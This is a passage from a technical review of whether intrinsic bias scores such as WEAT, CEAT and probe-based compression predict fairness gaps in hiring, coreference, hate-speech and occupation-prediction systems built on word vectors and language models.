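With equal numbers of women and men, 0.02 nats of information about gender allow a gap of at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If only a tenth of the applicants are women, the same information allows a gap of up to 33 points. If the vectors reveal gender completely and the groups are equal in size, the information is 0.69 nats and the formula gives a limit of 1.18, which is no constraint because a gap cannot exceed 1.

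The formula published by Gupta and colleagues allows a gap of about 0.4 for 0.02 nats and equal groups, twice as much, because one step of their proof is looser than it needs to be. On UCI Adult, a standard dataset in fairness research, the gaps they measured stayed within their limit and shrank as the information decreased. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses the same result to seek a guarantee for every program later built on a set of vectors.

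The ceiling is the largest gap possible, and the actual gap can be much smaller. In the earlier list, where 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers were women, job and gender had 0.278 bits (0.193 nats) of mutual information, which allows a gap of up to 62 points. A program that selects every nurse takes 80% of the women and 20% of the men, a gap of 60 points, so the ceiling is nearly as low as it could be. A program that has the same list but picks names at random has an expected gap of zero.

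The ceiling also fails if the program has any source of information besides the vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract example, adapted here to the hospital. Suppose half the women and half the men apply for day shifts, and the rest apply for night shifts. One number in the vector is 1 for women who want days and men who want nights, and 0 for everyone else. A program cannot infer gender from this number alone, but it can work out every applicant's gender if it also reads the shift from the application form.

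### Why a low probe result is no guarantee

To use the ceiling, a developer needs an upper bound on I(A; Z), but a probe can only give a lower bound. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe a case in which the estimate is badly wrong. A probe always gives the correct gender a probability slightly above one half, for example 51%. Its cross-entropy is then 0.673 nats, so the estimated information is 0.693 - 0.673 = 0.02 nats. According to the formula, no program could then have a gap above 20 points. But the gender the probe rates as more likely is correct for every applicant, so a program that selected everyone rated more likely to be a man would have a gap of 100 points.

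Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by training a new model that adds random noise to each person's vector, which lets them calculate an upper limit on the information that remains. The method only works for vectors designed this way, so someone who has downloaded BERT can't use it to check whether BERT's vectors are safe.

For such models, even a perfect estimate would probably be useless as a ceiling. Pimentel and colleagues show that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, provided that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vector. By the same reasoning, if every biography contains *she* or *he*, its vector contains close to 0.69 nats of information about gender, and the ceiling allows a gap of any size. That would be true whether the model had strong stereotypes or none, since mutual information does not measure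 how easily a program can extract gender or whether doing so would help with its task.

### Equal selection rates and unequal errors

The ceiling concerns selection rates, and a low ceiling can coexist with large gaps in error rates. In the hospital example, 40% of the women and 60% of the men were qualified. Suppose a program selects a share q of qualified applicants and a share u of unqualified ones, and that both shares are the same for women and men. Equal selection rates would then require

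0.4q + 0.6u = 0.6q + 0.4u

which is true only if q = u. Such a program selects unqualified applicants as often as qualified ones, so it is worthless. If the vectors contain no gender information at all, the selection rates have to be equal, and any useful program must therefore make more errors of some kind about one group than about the other.

He and colleagues prove a general version of this for image embeddings, including one for average scores. The conflict arises whenever the groups differ in how many people are qualified, so a developer who wants equal true-positive and false-positive rates could be worse off using vectors with every trace of gender removed.

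Belrose and colleagues altered the BERT vectors of biographies so that the average vector was the same for women and men, then measured the error rates of a linear classifier that predicts a person's profession. The typical gap in true-positive rate between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the altered vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, even though the average vectors were still the same for both groups.

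### What a low cosine score can hide

By the same algebra, a low score does not establish that a system is fair. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the inference from low scores to fairness on two sets of vectors that other researchers had "debiased". Bolukbasi and colleagues had taken vectors trained on Google News and removed the component along their gender direction from the vector of every word that is gender-neutral by definition. Zhao and colleagues (2018) had trained a version of GloVe that concentrates gender in the last number of each vector, which the user can delete. Both groups measured bias by a word's position along the line between *he* and *she*, and little or no bias remained by that measure.

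Gonen and Goldberg noticed that these debiasing methods hardly change how close neutral words are to each other. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*. They took the words most strongly associated with either gender before debiasing and tested whether the debiased vectors still showed which gender each word had been associated with.

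| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters without labels: share that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 words: accuracy on 4,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Professions: correlation between original lean and number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

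Guessing would give about 50% in the first two tests. With the GloVe vectors, the treatment cost the classifier only about two percentage points.

Some of what the classifier recovers is probably subject matter. The words that had leaned furthest towards *she* in the Google News vectors included *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and those furthest towards *he* included *rookie* and *journeyman*. Sports terms will stay close together in any useful vectors, and a classifier can separate them from words about motherhood without using gender. But this does not make the vectors safer, because a résumé program could also learn from its training data to prefer applicants who mention topics men mention more often.

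Gonen and Goldberg think this kind of indirect learning is more likely to lead to discrimination than closeness to *he* or *she*, which they compare to a party trick. They showed that the information was still available to a résumé classifier, but they did not train one to test whether it would use that information. The classifier they did train was non-linear, so we cannot tell from its accuracy how much a simple weighted sum could extract.

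WEAT still detected gender associations in both sets of debiased vectors when Gonen and Goldberg used first names such as *Amy* and *John* to represent women and men. They repeated three of its gender tests on each set, and all six results were statistically significant. They avoided words like *girl* and *brother* because the debiasing methods handle those well. A developer who tested the vectors with those words might have concluded that the bias was gone.

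### From word lists to documents

A hiring program reads whole résumés, whereas WEAT uses a few dozen words. Suppose a program represents each résumé by the average of its static word vectors. The difference between the women's and the men's average vectors is then

f - m = sum over all words of (share of women's text - share of men's text) × word vector

If *engineer* makes up 1% of the words in both groups' résumés, its vector cancels out, no matter how close it lies to male words. *Softball* remains in the sum if women write it more often than men do. A word therefore affects the gap through differences in who uses it, and WEAT contains no information about that. (Contextual vectors complicate this, because *engineer* may get a different vector in a résumé that mentions a women's college.)

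The cancellation does not help if the program ranks résumés by their cosine similarity to the job title, as one of the earlier hospital programs did.

A test may also depend on words that the program rarely encounters. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had this problem several times when they compared WEAT with the behaviour of working systems. Their Spanish test for bias against migrants used first names, but people on Twitter mostly refer to each other by account name. One of their English tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to, contained no first names, so they replaced the names in WEAT's career test with general words for women and men. They altered the Spanish vectors using lists of mostly formal words from news and scientific articles, which are a poor match for tweets.

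General text and task text can differ in the same way for contextual models. Orgad and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason their probe-based score, compression, tracked outcome gaps better than CEAT, which they computed on text unrelated to the task.

### Bias from past decisions

The weights were given in the two-number example, but a real system learns them from past decisions. If the hospital's managers judged applicants only by skill, training should arrive at weights close to (0, 1). If they preferred men, training on the same vectors will move the weights towards (-1, 1), because those weights reproduce the managers' decisions better.

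In a similar comparison, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from biographies, using a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. They then froze everything except the final linear layer, so that the model's vectors could not change, and retrained that layer on the full data, in which, for example, women were 15% of the software engineers.

After the retraining, the correlation across occupations between the true-positive-rate gap and the share of women was 0.70, up from 0.32. The sum of the false-positive-rate gaps over all occupations rose from 0.03 to 0.08. Every biography had the same vector in both systems, so no score computed from those vectors could have shown which system had the larger gaps.

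## Experiments comparing scores with trained systems

Algebra shows that an association in the word vectors may have no effect on a system's decisions, but only experiments can show how often this happens. Researchers need many systems with different association scores to check whether higher scores go with larger outcome gaps. Some have altered word vectors to do this, while others have compared existing language models or changed the training data. This choice of method accounts for much of the disagreement between their results.

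### Altering static vectors

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier research that had tested whether debiasing word vectors makes applications fairer. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, computed WEAT scores, trained a downstream system on the vectors and measured its outcome gap. Then they made the vectors more or less biased and took both measurements again. After many repetitions, they calculated the correlation between the WEAT scores and the outcome gap.

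The researchers altered the word vectors in two ways. Dataset balancing changes the text before training. Deleting some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", lowers the bias, and deleting sentences that contradict the stereotype raises it. The researchers removed less than 5% of the text to keep its size nearly the same. Attract-Repel changes the vectors after training by pulling some pairs of words together and pushing others apart. To lower the bias, it moves *she* towards *analyst* and away from *housekeeper*.

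They avoided Bolukbasi's method of removing a gender direction because they expected it to lower WEAT scores without affecting the application, since Gonen and Goldberg had found that it leaves each word's neighbours almost unchanged. The methods they used instead move whole clusters of words, which should have made WEAT scores more likely to track bias in the application.

One of the downstream systems does coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. The researchers tested it on WinoBias, in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The pronoun refers to the physician, so *he* fits the stereotype and *she* contradicts it. The outcome gap is the difference in precision or recall between the two versions. (Recall is another name for the true-positive rate.)

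The other system is the text CNN that detects hate speech in tweets. For English, the researchers labelled the test tweets by hand according to whether they targeted men, women or neither. For Spanish, they used tweets with labels for abuse of women and of migrants.

| Task | Relation between WEAT and the outcome gap |
|---|---|
| English coreference, word2vec | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall |
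| English coreference, fastText | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive with Attract-Repel and negative with dataset balancing |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | No positive correlation; moderate negative one for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Positive only for recall with fastText and dataset balancing; negative for precision with word2vec |

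The third row is especially strong evidence against WEAT as a predictor. A rise in WEAT went with a larger recall gap when the researchers altered the finished vectors, but with a smaller one when they altered the text. Someone who knows only the score therefore can't tell whether the gap will grow or shrink.

With unaltered vectors, changing the embedding algorithm also reversed the text CNN's precision gap between hate speech against men and hate speech against women. Precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech against men with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. Recall was 6 points lower for hate speech against men with both algorithms.

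The Spanish results are weaker evidence. The existing Spanish WEAT was a literal translation in which nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote new lists with masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*. That left one test for each kind of bias and fewer data points than in English. The researchers suspect the single positive result for migrants is noise.

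They attribute the poor results for fastText to its use of word fragments. Because the vector for *childish* includes the fragments of *child*, a change meant for one word can spread to many others. They expect contextual models to behave even less predictably, because those models also use fragments and have many more layers.

They advise against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. A developer could look for a combination of word list, algorithm and task in which WEAT does predict the gap, but would have to measure the gap anyway to confirm this.

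### Matching the score to the task

The main reply to this study is that WEAT and the tasks measured different biases. The three English WEAT tests compared words for career with family, mathematics with arts, and science with arts. WinoBias concerns jobs such as *physician* and *secretary*. A system could easily link *physician* to *he* without linking *algebra* to men.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with words from the tasks themselves. For coreference, their WEAT compared WinoBias's stereotypically male and female jobs with *he*/*him* and *she*/*her*. They varied the strength of dataset balancing and Attract-Repel to produce 45 sets of vectors, more than twice as many as the earlier study had. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps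 in precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall. Type 2 sentences, unlike type 1, contain grammatical clues to the right answer.

| Vectors and sentences | WEAT with WinoBias words | WEAT with the original lists |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, type 1 | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| word2vec, type 2 | 0.90 to 0.91 | -0.16 to -0.09 |
| fastText, type 1 | 0.91 | -0.12 to -0.08 |
| fastText, type 2 | 0.88 to 0.89 | -0.22 to -0.17 |

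WEAT predicts the coreference gap well when its words match those in the coreference test. It works as well for fastText as for word2vec, so fastText's use of word fragments does not in itself make WEAT a worse predictor.

The table overstates how much the choice of words in the score matters, though, because Katô and Miyao also changed the words they used to alter the vectors. In the left column, they used the WinoBias words both in the score and, along with similar words, to alter the vectors. In the right column, they altered the vectors with words related to the original lists. Those alterations may have hardly moved *physician* and *secretary*, in which case the coreference gap would have varied mostly by chance and no score could have predicted it. The experiment shows that moving *physician* towards *he* makes a system link the two more often, but not that WEAT would correctly rank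 vectors that differ for other reasons, such as their training text.

With the original lists, Katô and Miyao also failed to reproduce the moderate correlation for word2vec that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found. Katô and Miyao used about seven times as much Wikipedia text, converted it to lower case and calculated a different kind of correlation, any of which could explain the difference.

Even when the matched WEAT score was zero, the word2vec system's F1 was about 10 percentage points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against replacing WinoBias with WEAT, since a developer who relied on WEAT would underestimate the bias.

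For hate speech, matching WEAT's word lists to the tweets barely helped. The researchers examined gender and race, and for race they compared tweets that a dialect model classified as white-sounding or African-American-sounding. They used PMI to find words typical of each group and of hateful and harmless tweets, then chose the final lists by hand. WEAT's correlations with the outcome gaps ranged from -0.23 to 0.33, and only one of the twelve was statistically significant.

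This is partly because a stronger association should push precision and recall in opposite directions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 African-American-sounding tweets are hateful, and that a detector flags 80 of the hateful tweets and 20 harmless ones. Its precision and recall are both 80%. If the detector associates the dialect more strongly with hate, it might flag 90 hateful tweets and 45 harmless ones. Recall then rises to 90% and precision falls to 67%, but F1 only slips from 80% to 77%, so measuring only F1 would miss most of the change.

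All eight correlations for precision and recall have the sign expected from this reasoning, but the largest is only 0.33. Since precision and recall from the same detector are not independent, this is at most slight evidence of a weak effect.

Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks themselves differ. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the detector has to consider the rest of the tweet, which WEAT does not measure. WinoBias tests which job goes with which pronoun, which is almost the same association that WEAT measures in the vectors. The strongest evidence for WEAT's predictive validity therefore comes from a task that is itself close to an association test. Deciding whether to interview an applicant is more like classifying a tweet, because it depends on a whole document.

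### Comparing existing language models

A developer choosing between BERT and RoBERTa needs to know whether the model with the lower bias score will produce the fairer system. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. They computed CEAT and Kurita's fill-in score for each pre-trained model. They then fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, and measured how often the detectors wrongly flagged harmless text that mentioned a particular group. They also had twelve of the models complete sentences about different groups, and used classifiers to rate the completions for toxicity and sentiment.

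The researchers calculated each measure's variance between groups, such as racial groups, and then correlated these variances across models. The correlations ranged from -0.58 to 0.73. Few were significantly positive, and some of those for religion were significantly negative.

The researchers then looked for mismatches between CEAT's words and the outcomes. CEAT had tested how groups were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, but most of the outcomes concerned toxicity. When the researchers replaced these words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones, the correlations with the toxicity outcomes generally rose. The table shows the figure for pleasant and unpleasant words before the arrow and the figure for toxic and non-toxic words after it.

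| Outcome | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, toxicity detector | -0.12 → 0.04 | -0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| False alarms, hate-speech detector | -0.12 → 0.17 | -0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of completions | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose, so the objection about mismatched biases applies to contextual models too. But most of the new correlations are still not statistically significant. The highest, 0.91, is for text written by models that had not been fine-tuned as classifiers.

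Other corrections made less difference. Cao and colleagues also compared StereoSet scores, which measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with how stereotyped the model's completions were. For race, the correlation rose from -0.18 to 0.08 when they limited both measures to the same four groups, and from -0.18 to 0.02 when they used similar text for both. Neither of the higher correlations differs significantly from zero.

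Some of the noise comes from the outcome measures. When the researchers raised GPT-2's temperature, which controls how varied its output is, from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of completions with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%, even though the vectors stayed the same.

Because these correlations use variances, even a strong one would also not show that CEAT and the outcomes agree about which group a model treats worse. A detector that is harsher on Christians can have the same variance as one that is harsher on Muslims. Another objection, from Katô and Miyao, is that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so the study lacked models with deliberately different levels of bias.

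*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* had the same problem with even fewer models. Its researchers fine-tuned five models, including two sizes of BERT and one of RoBERTa, to predict people's occupations from their biographies. In the 2021 preprint, some scores correlated strongly with the gap in true-positive rates between women and men. One was Tan and Celis's version of WEAT, which uses the tested word's own vector and which the preprint recommends as part of a mix of scores. However, the abstract of the 2022 version reports "no tangible evidence" of a relation between scores and outcomes.

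Five models are too few to establish whether the scores are related to bias in trained systems. With five data points, a correlation must be above about 0.88 or below about −0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. A study that tests many scores could easily find one such correlation by chance, and it could also easily miss a real but moderate relation. Both versions recommend testing the downstream system directly.

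### What survives fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes in a pre-trained model carry over to systems built on it. If the hypothesis is true, correcting the model once would help all of those systems. They tested it by altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

Their first task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person held from an online biography with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, the outcome was the true-positive rate for biographies that had originally used *she* divided by the rate for those that had used *he*. The association score was Kurita's fill-in score for the same 28 occupations, so the mismatch that Katô and Miyao criticised does not arise.

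Steed and colleagues changed the associations by adding random noise to RoBERTa's word vectors, skipping pre-training, or applying SentDebias, which removes estimated bias directions from the vectors at an adjustable strength. These changes altered the fill-in scores, but the outcomes stayed much the same. At every strength of SentDebias, the system was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the surgeon was male rather than female.

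The model without pre-training had random weights before fine-tuning, so it could not have contained any stereotypes at that point. Its accuracy on the biographies was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for the pre-trained model, but the two models' outcomes for the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93. The model without pre-training must have learned from the biographies which occupations to associate with women.

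The second task was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The outcome measure was how often the detector flagged harmless comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms. Adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the typical bias but did not reduce the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing *gay*. This comparison is less informative because the detector's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4% without pre-training.

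In unaltered RoBERTa, association scores predicted outcomes to some extent, with correlations of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this to cultural patterns that appear in both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data. They tested this explanation with a regression that included the association score and the share of each occupation's biographies that were about women.

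A 10% increase in the share of women went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of true-positive rates. A 0.3 reduction in the fill-in score, about as much as SentDebias achieved for *nurse*, went with a change of only 0.5%, opposite to the direction the hypothesis predicts. For toxic comments, the association score mattered more, but still less than the data. A one-standard-deviation rise in negative associations went with 3.7% more false alarms, and a 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic comments among those mentioning a group went with 6.3% more.

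A score can therefore help predict bias in a trained system even when lowering the score does not reduce that bias. Developers may be able to use it to choose which occupations to check, since the biographies probably contain the same stereotypes as the text RoBERTa learned from. Lowering the score does not remove those stereotypes from the biographies.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports a more hopeful result for correcting a model once, before adapting it to a new task. The researchers first fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks with a training objective that penalised bias. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on another task without that objective. Across hate-speech detection, toxicity detection and coreference resolution, the final systems were less biased than systems trained without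 the first stage.

The two studies can be reconciled because they test different methods. SentDebias removes directions from word vectors, whereas the two-stage method in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* trains the whole model to make fairer decisions on a task. Some of what the model learns can evidently survive a second round of fine-tuning. This supports the view that a model's internal properties before fine-tuning can affect its later decisions, but it is not evidence that WEAT or CEAT measures the relevant properties.

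### Changing the fine-tuning data

Orgad and colleagues altered the fine-tuning data to make RoBERTa's decisions fairer, then measured how the model's vectors had changed. They computed both CEAT and compression, the score for how easily a probe can extract gender, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

The coreference resolution experiments compared the original training text with three altered versions: one with no names, one with extra copies of sentences with the genders swapped, and one with both changes. The table shows compression and the F1 gap, in percentage points, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences.

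| Training text | Compression | F1 gap | F1 gap after retraining the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Names removed | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Gender-swapped copies added | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both changes | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Across all the models, compression explained 82% of the variance in the F1 gap and CEAT explained 25%. The last column comes from a further test, in which the researchers froze the fine-tuned RoBERTa and retrained only the classification part on the original text. Compression still explained 71% of the variance, while CEAT explained less than 1%.

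The 82% is impressive, but it depends heavily on a large difference between two clusters of models, those trained with gender-swapped copies of the text and those trained without. A calculation from the published averages and standard deviations shows that this difference alone would produce a figure of about 77%. Compression clearly detects whether the training text included gender-swapped copies, but it is much less certain how well it ranks models within a cluster, where the differences are smaller.

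The comparison with CEAT is also uneven because the probe used the same WinoBias sentences and jobs as the outcome measure, while CEAT used unrelated text. A cosine score for the WinoBias jobs might have done better, as it did with static vectors.

The results were much weaker for occupation prediction. The researchers either removed or copied biographies to balance women and men within each occupation, or removed names and gendered words from the biographies. One outcome measure was the correlation across occupations between the gap in true-positive rates and the share of women.

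| Training biographies | Compression | Outcome correlation | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by copying biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Before retraining, compression explained about 5% of the variance in this outcome and CEAT about 4%. Across all outcome measures, compression explained at most 35% (for the sum of false-positive-rate gaps) and CEAT at most 8%.

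The third row shows why compression did badly. Removing biographies made the decisions much fairer but left gender nearly as easy to extract as before, and retraining on the original biographies brought the bias back. After retraining, compression explained 30% of the variance in the outcome correlation, and up to 57% for other measures. Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression can reveal superficial debiasing, in which a model's decisions become fairer but its vectors would still support biased ones.

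Compression therefore measures the risk of reusing a model more than it measures present discrimination. The system in the third row is fairer than the others as long as nobody retrains it. A second company that downloads the model and adds its own last layer could bring the bias back without knowing it. High compression would be a useful warning of that risk, but it isn't always accurate. The model trained on copied biographies had the highest compression, yet after retraining it had the second-lowest sum of false-positive-rate gaps.

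In an experiment with a frozen RoBERTa, the researchers trained only a last layer on the pre-trained vectors. The outcome correlation was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 when biographies were removed to balance the data, while accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. Both systems used the same vectors, so their association scores would again have been identical, and no other score based only on the vectors could have distinguished them.

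This result seems to conflict with Steed and colleagues' finding that balancing the biographies had little effect on RoBERTa, but their biographies contained no pronouns. When biographies include *she*, a model trained on an unbalanced set can learn to use that word to guess the occupation, and balancing removes the correlation between the two. Without pronouns, the model has to rely on subtler differences in wording. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe could still identify gender 68.8% of the time after they removed names and gendered words, compared with 90.7% before. In nurses' biographies, words such as *midwife* pointed to women, and *emergency* and *forces* to men.

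Correlating errors with the share of women in each occupation, the outcome correlation, also required an arbitrary choice of data. Orgad and colleagues normally took that share from the biographies. When they used American labour statistics instead, the relation between compression and the outcome correlation disappeared. They also repeated the occupation experiment with DeBERTa, another model related to BERT. The general pattern was similar but weaker, and compression explained at most 8% of the variance in any outcome before retraining and at most 25% after it.

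### BERT and Llama 2 before and after mitigation

Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*, also examined how mitigation changes vectors. They compared BERT with a version trained on gender-swapped text, after fine-tuning both to predict which candidates a recruitment system would shortlist. They also compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback.

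For each model, the experiment measured the cosines between gender words and job words in many texts and compared the distributions for male and female words. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For Llama 2, the experiment used pairs of sentences such as "The firefighter is a man. The man is a firefighter." and took the gender word from either the first or the second sentence.

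| Model and jobs | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, *HR* | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| BERT, *plumber* | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2, female jobs, gender word in second sentence | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2, male jobs, gender word in second sentence | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2, female jobs, gender word in first sentence | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2, male jobs, gender word in first sentence | 0.09 | 0.08 |

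Most of the differences shrank after mitigation, but one for Llama 2 grew and became statistically significant. The difference for *plumber* was no longer significant, although it was larger than the difference for *HR*, which remained significant. The sample for *plumber* must have been much smaller. In the original BERT, *plumber* was also closer to *female* than to *male*, the reverse of the stereotype, so a smaller difference for *plumber* is not evidence of a weaker stereotype.

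Nizhnichenkov and colleagues say that the mitigation succeeded and that changes in the vectors partly explain why. But they do not report whether either version of BERT shortlisted women and men at different rates, even though their data included each candidate's gender. They leave the link between vectors and fairer behaviour to future research. The comparison for Llama 2 is even less controlled, because training with human feedback changes much more than gender associations.

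### How the designs explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in what the researchers varied and in when they computed the score.

| Study | What varied | When the researchers computed the score |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues; Katô and Miyao | Static vectors | Before training the system, with the vectors then frozen |
| Cao and colleagues; *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* | The pre-trained model | Before fine-tuning |
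| Steed and colleagues | Mainly RoBERTa's weights before fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning |
| Orgad and colleagues | The fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning |

In the first row, the system uses the same vectors that WEAT measured, so moving the vectors for the job words that the task depends on may well change the outcome. In the second and third rows, fine-tuning changes the vectors after the researchers have measured them, and a model can learn new associations from hundreds of thousands of biographies. A weak correlation is therefore unsurprising, even if the score was accurate before fine-tuning.

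In the last row, the score measures the vectors that the finished system uses, and the altered data affected both those vectors and the system's decisions. Gender-swapped sentences changed the vectors and decisions together, which produced the strong result for coreference. Removing biographies changed mainly the last layer, so the score did not track the outcome. The 82% and the 5% come from the same score and model, and the main differences are the task and the kind of data the researchers changed.

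Goldfarb-Tarrant's prediction that larger models would only weaken the relation was therefore too pessimistic for at least one score and one task. Their practical advice still holds, because a developer cannot know whether a new task will resemble coreference or occupation prediction without measuring the outcome gap.

The designs also suit different decisions. Someone who wants to make a system fairer by lowering its WEAT score needs evidence from altered vectors, while choosing a model to download requires comparisons between models. The high correlations from altered vectors help little with choosing a model, because BERT and GPT-2 differ in many ways besides the distance between *physician* and *he*.

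## Associations and decisions in prompted language models

WEAT requires a model's vectors, which the companies behind many leading language models do not release. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) contrasts model-level methods, which require vectors or probabilities, with output-level methods, which require only the model's answers. Researchers who study closed models now often measure association by asking the model to pair words, and then ask the same model to make decisions.

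A language model's existing associations could matter more when it is prompted than when it is fine-tuned. Much of the bias in fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa came from the records used to fine-tune them, and a company that only writes a prompt adds no such records.

### Asking a model to pair words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the Implicit Association Test (IAT) into a prompt. The model receives a shuffled list of words, such as *wedding*, *office*, *parents* and *salary*, and has to write *Julia* or *Ben* after each one. The score is

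(family words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (work words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) - 1

The association score runs from -1 to 1, where 0 means no association. In one test with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five humanities and two sciences to *girl*, and five sciences and two humanities to *boy*, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43.

In the second test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then decides which of two options to assign to each. For example, Julia and Ben are a married couple running workshops on weddings and on management, and the model has to suggest who should lead which. The score is the share of assignments that follow the stereotype or disadvantage the marginalised group, so a model that assigned people at random would score 0.5.

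Bai and colleagues gave both tests to eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and four models based on Llama. They used 33,600 different prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On each test, they found significant bias for 19 of the 21. GPT-4 had seemed almost unbiased on older benchmarks. For example, when a question about two people did not give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

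The models did not associate Asian or Hispanic names with unpleasant words, yet they tended to recommend applicants with such names for lower-status jobs. Anyone who relied on the word test alone would have missed this bias. Larger models had higher association scores, but their decisions were no more biased than those of smaller models. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word tests.

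Some of the decisions are only loosely discriminatory. The preprint of the article, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), lists all the scenarios. One of the 21 stereotypes concerns cake and carrots. In one scenario, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model decides which child should draw *painful* and which should draw *joyful*. The hiring scenario treats programmer and data analyst as lower-status jobs than sales representative, a ranking many programmers would dispute.

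### How well the pairings predict decisions

To test whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete an association task and a decision task in each of 617 prompts, then compared the answers. They also computed a cosine score for the same words, using the prompts as sentence templates. The preprint reports a separate logistic regression for each predictor.

| Predictor of a biased decision | Change in the odds per unit of score | Pseudo-R² |
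|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's word pairings | × 2.68 | 0.097 |
| Cosine score | × 1.36 | 0.015 |

The two scores have different units, so pseudo-R² gives the fairer comparison. It is the proportion by which a predictor reduces the cross-entropy of the predicted decisions. The word pairings reduce cross-entropy by about 10% and the cosine score reduces it by 1.5%. Both relations are statistically significant, but neither score predicts individual decisions well.

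The 2.68 is an increase in the odds of a discriminatory decision, although the article describes it as an increase in the chance. According to the fitted equation, the probability of a biased decision is 61% when the association score is 0 and 81% when it is 1. GPT-4 was therefore more likely than not to make a biased decision even when its word pairings showed no bias.

The comparison with cosines is seriously limited because OpenAI does not release GPT-4's vectors. Bai and colleagues instead used text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model, and added its larger version in the journal article. The low figure for cosines therefore shows that another model's vectors predict GPT-4's decisions poorly, but not how well GPT-4's own vectors would predict them. The two association scores correlated at 0.36 across prompts and 0.72 across stereotypes. Bai and colleagues also tested Llama 3, whose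 vectors are public, and again found that word pairings predicted decisions better than vectors did. This result is better evidence for their conclusion, though it comes from one small model.

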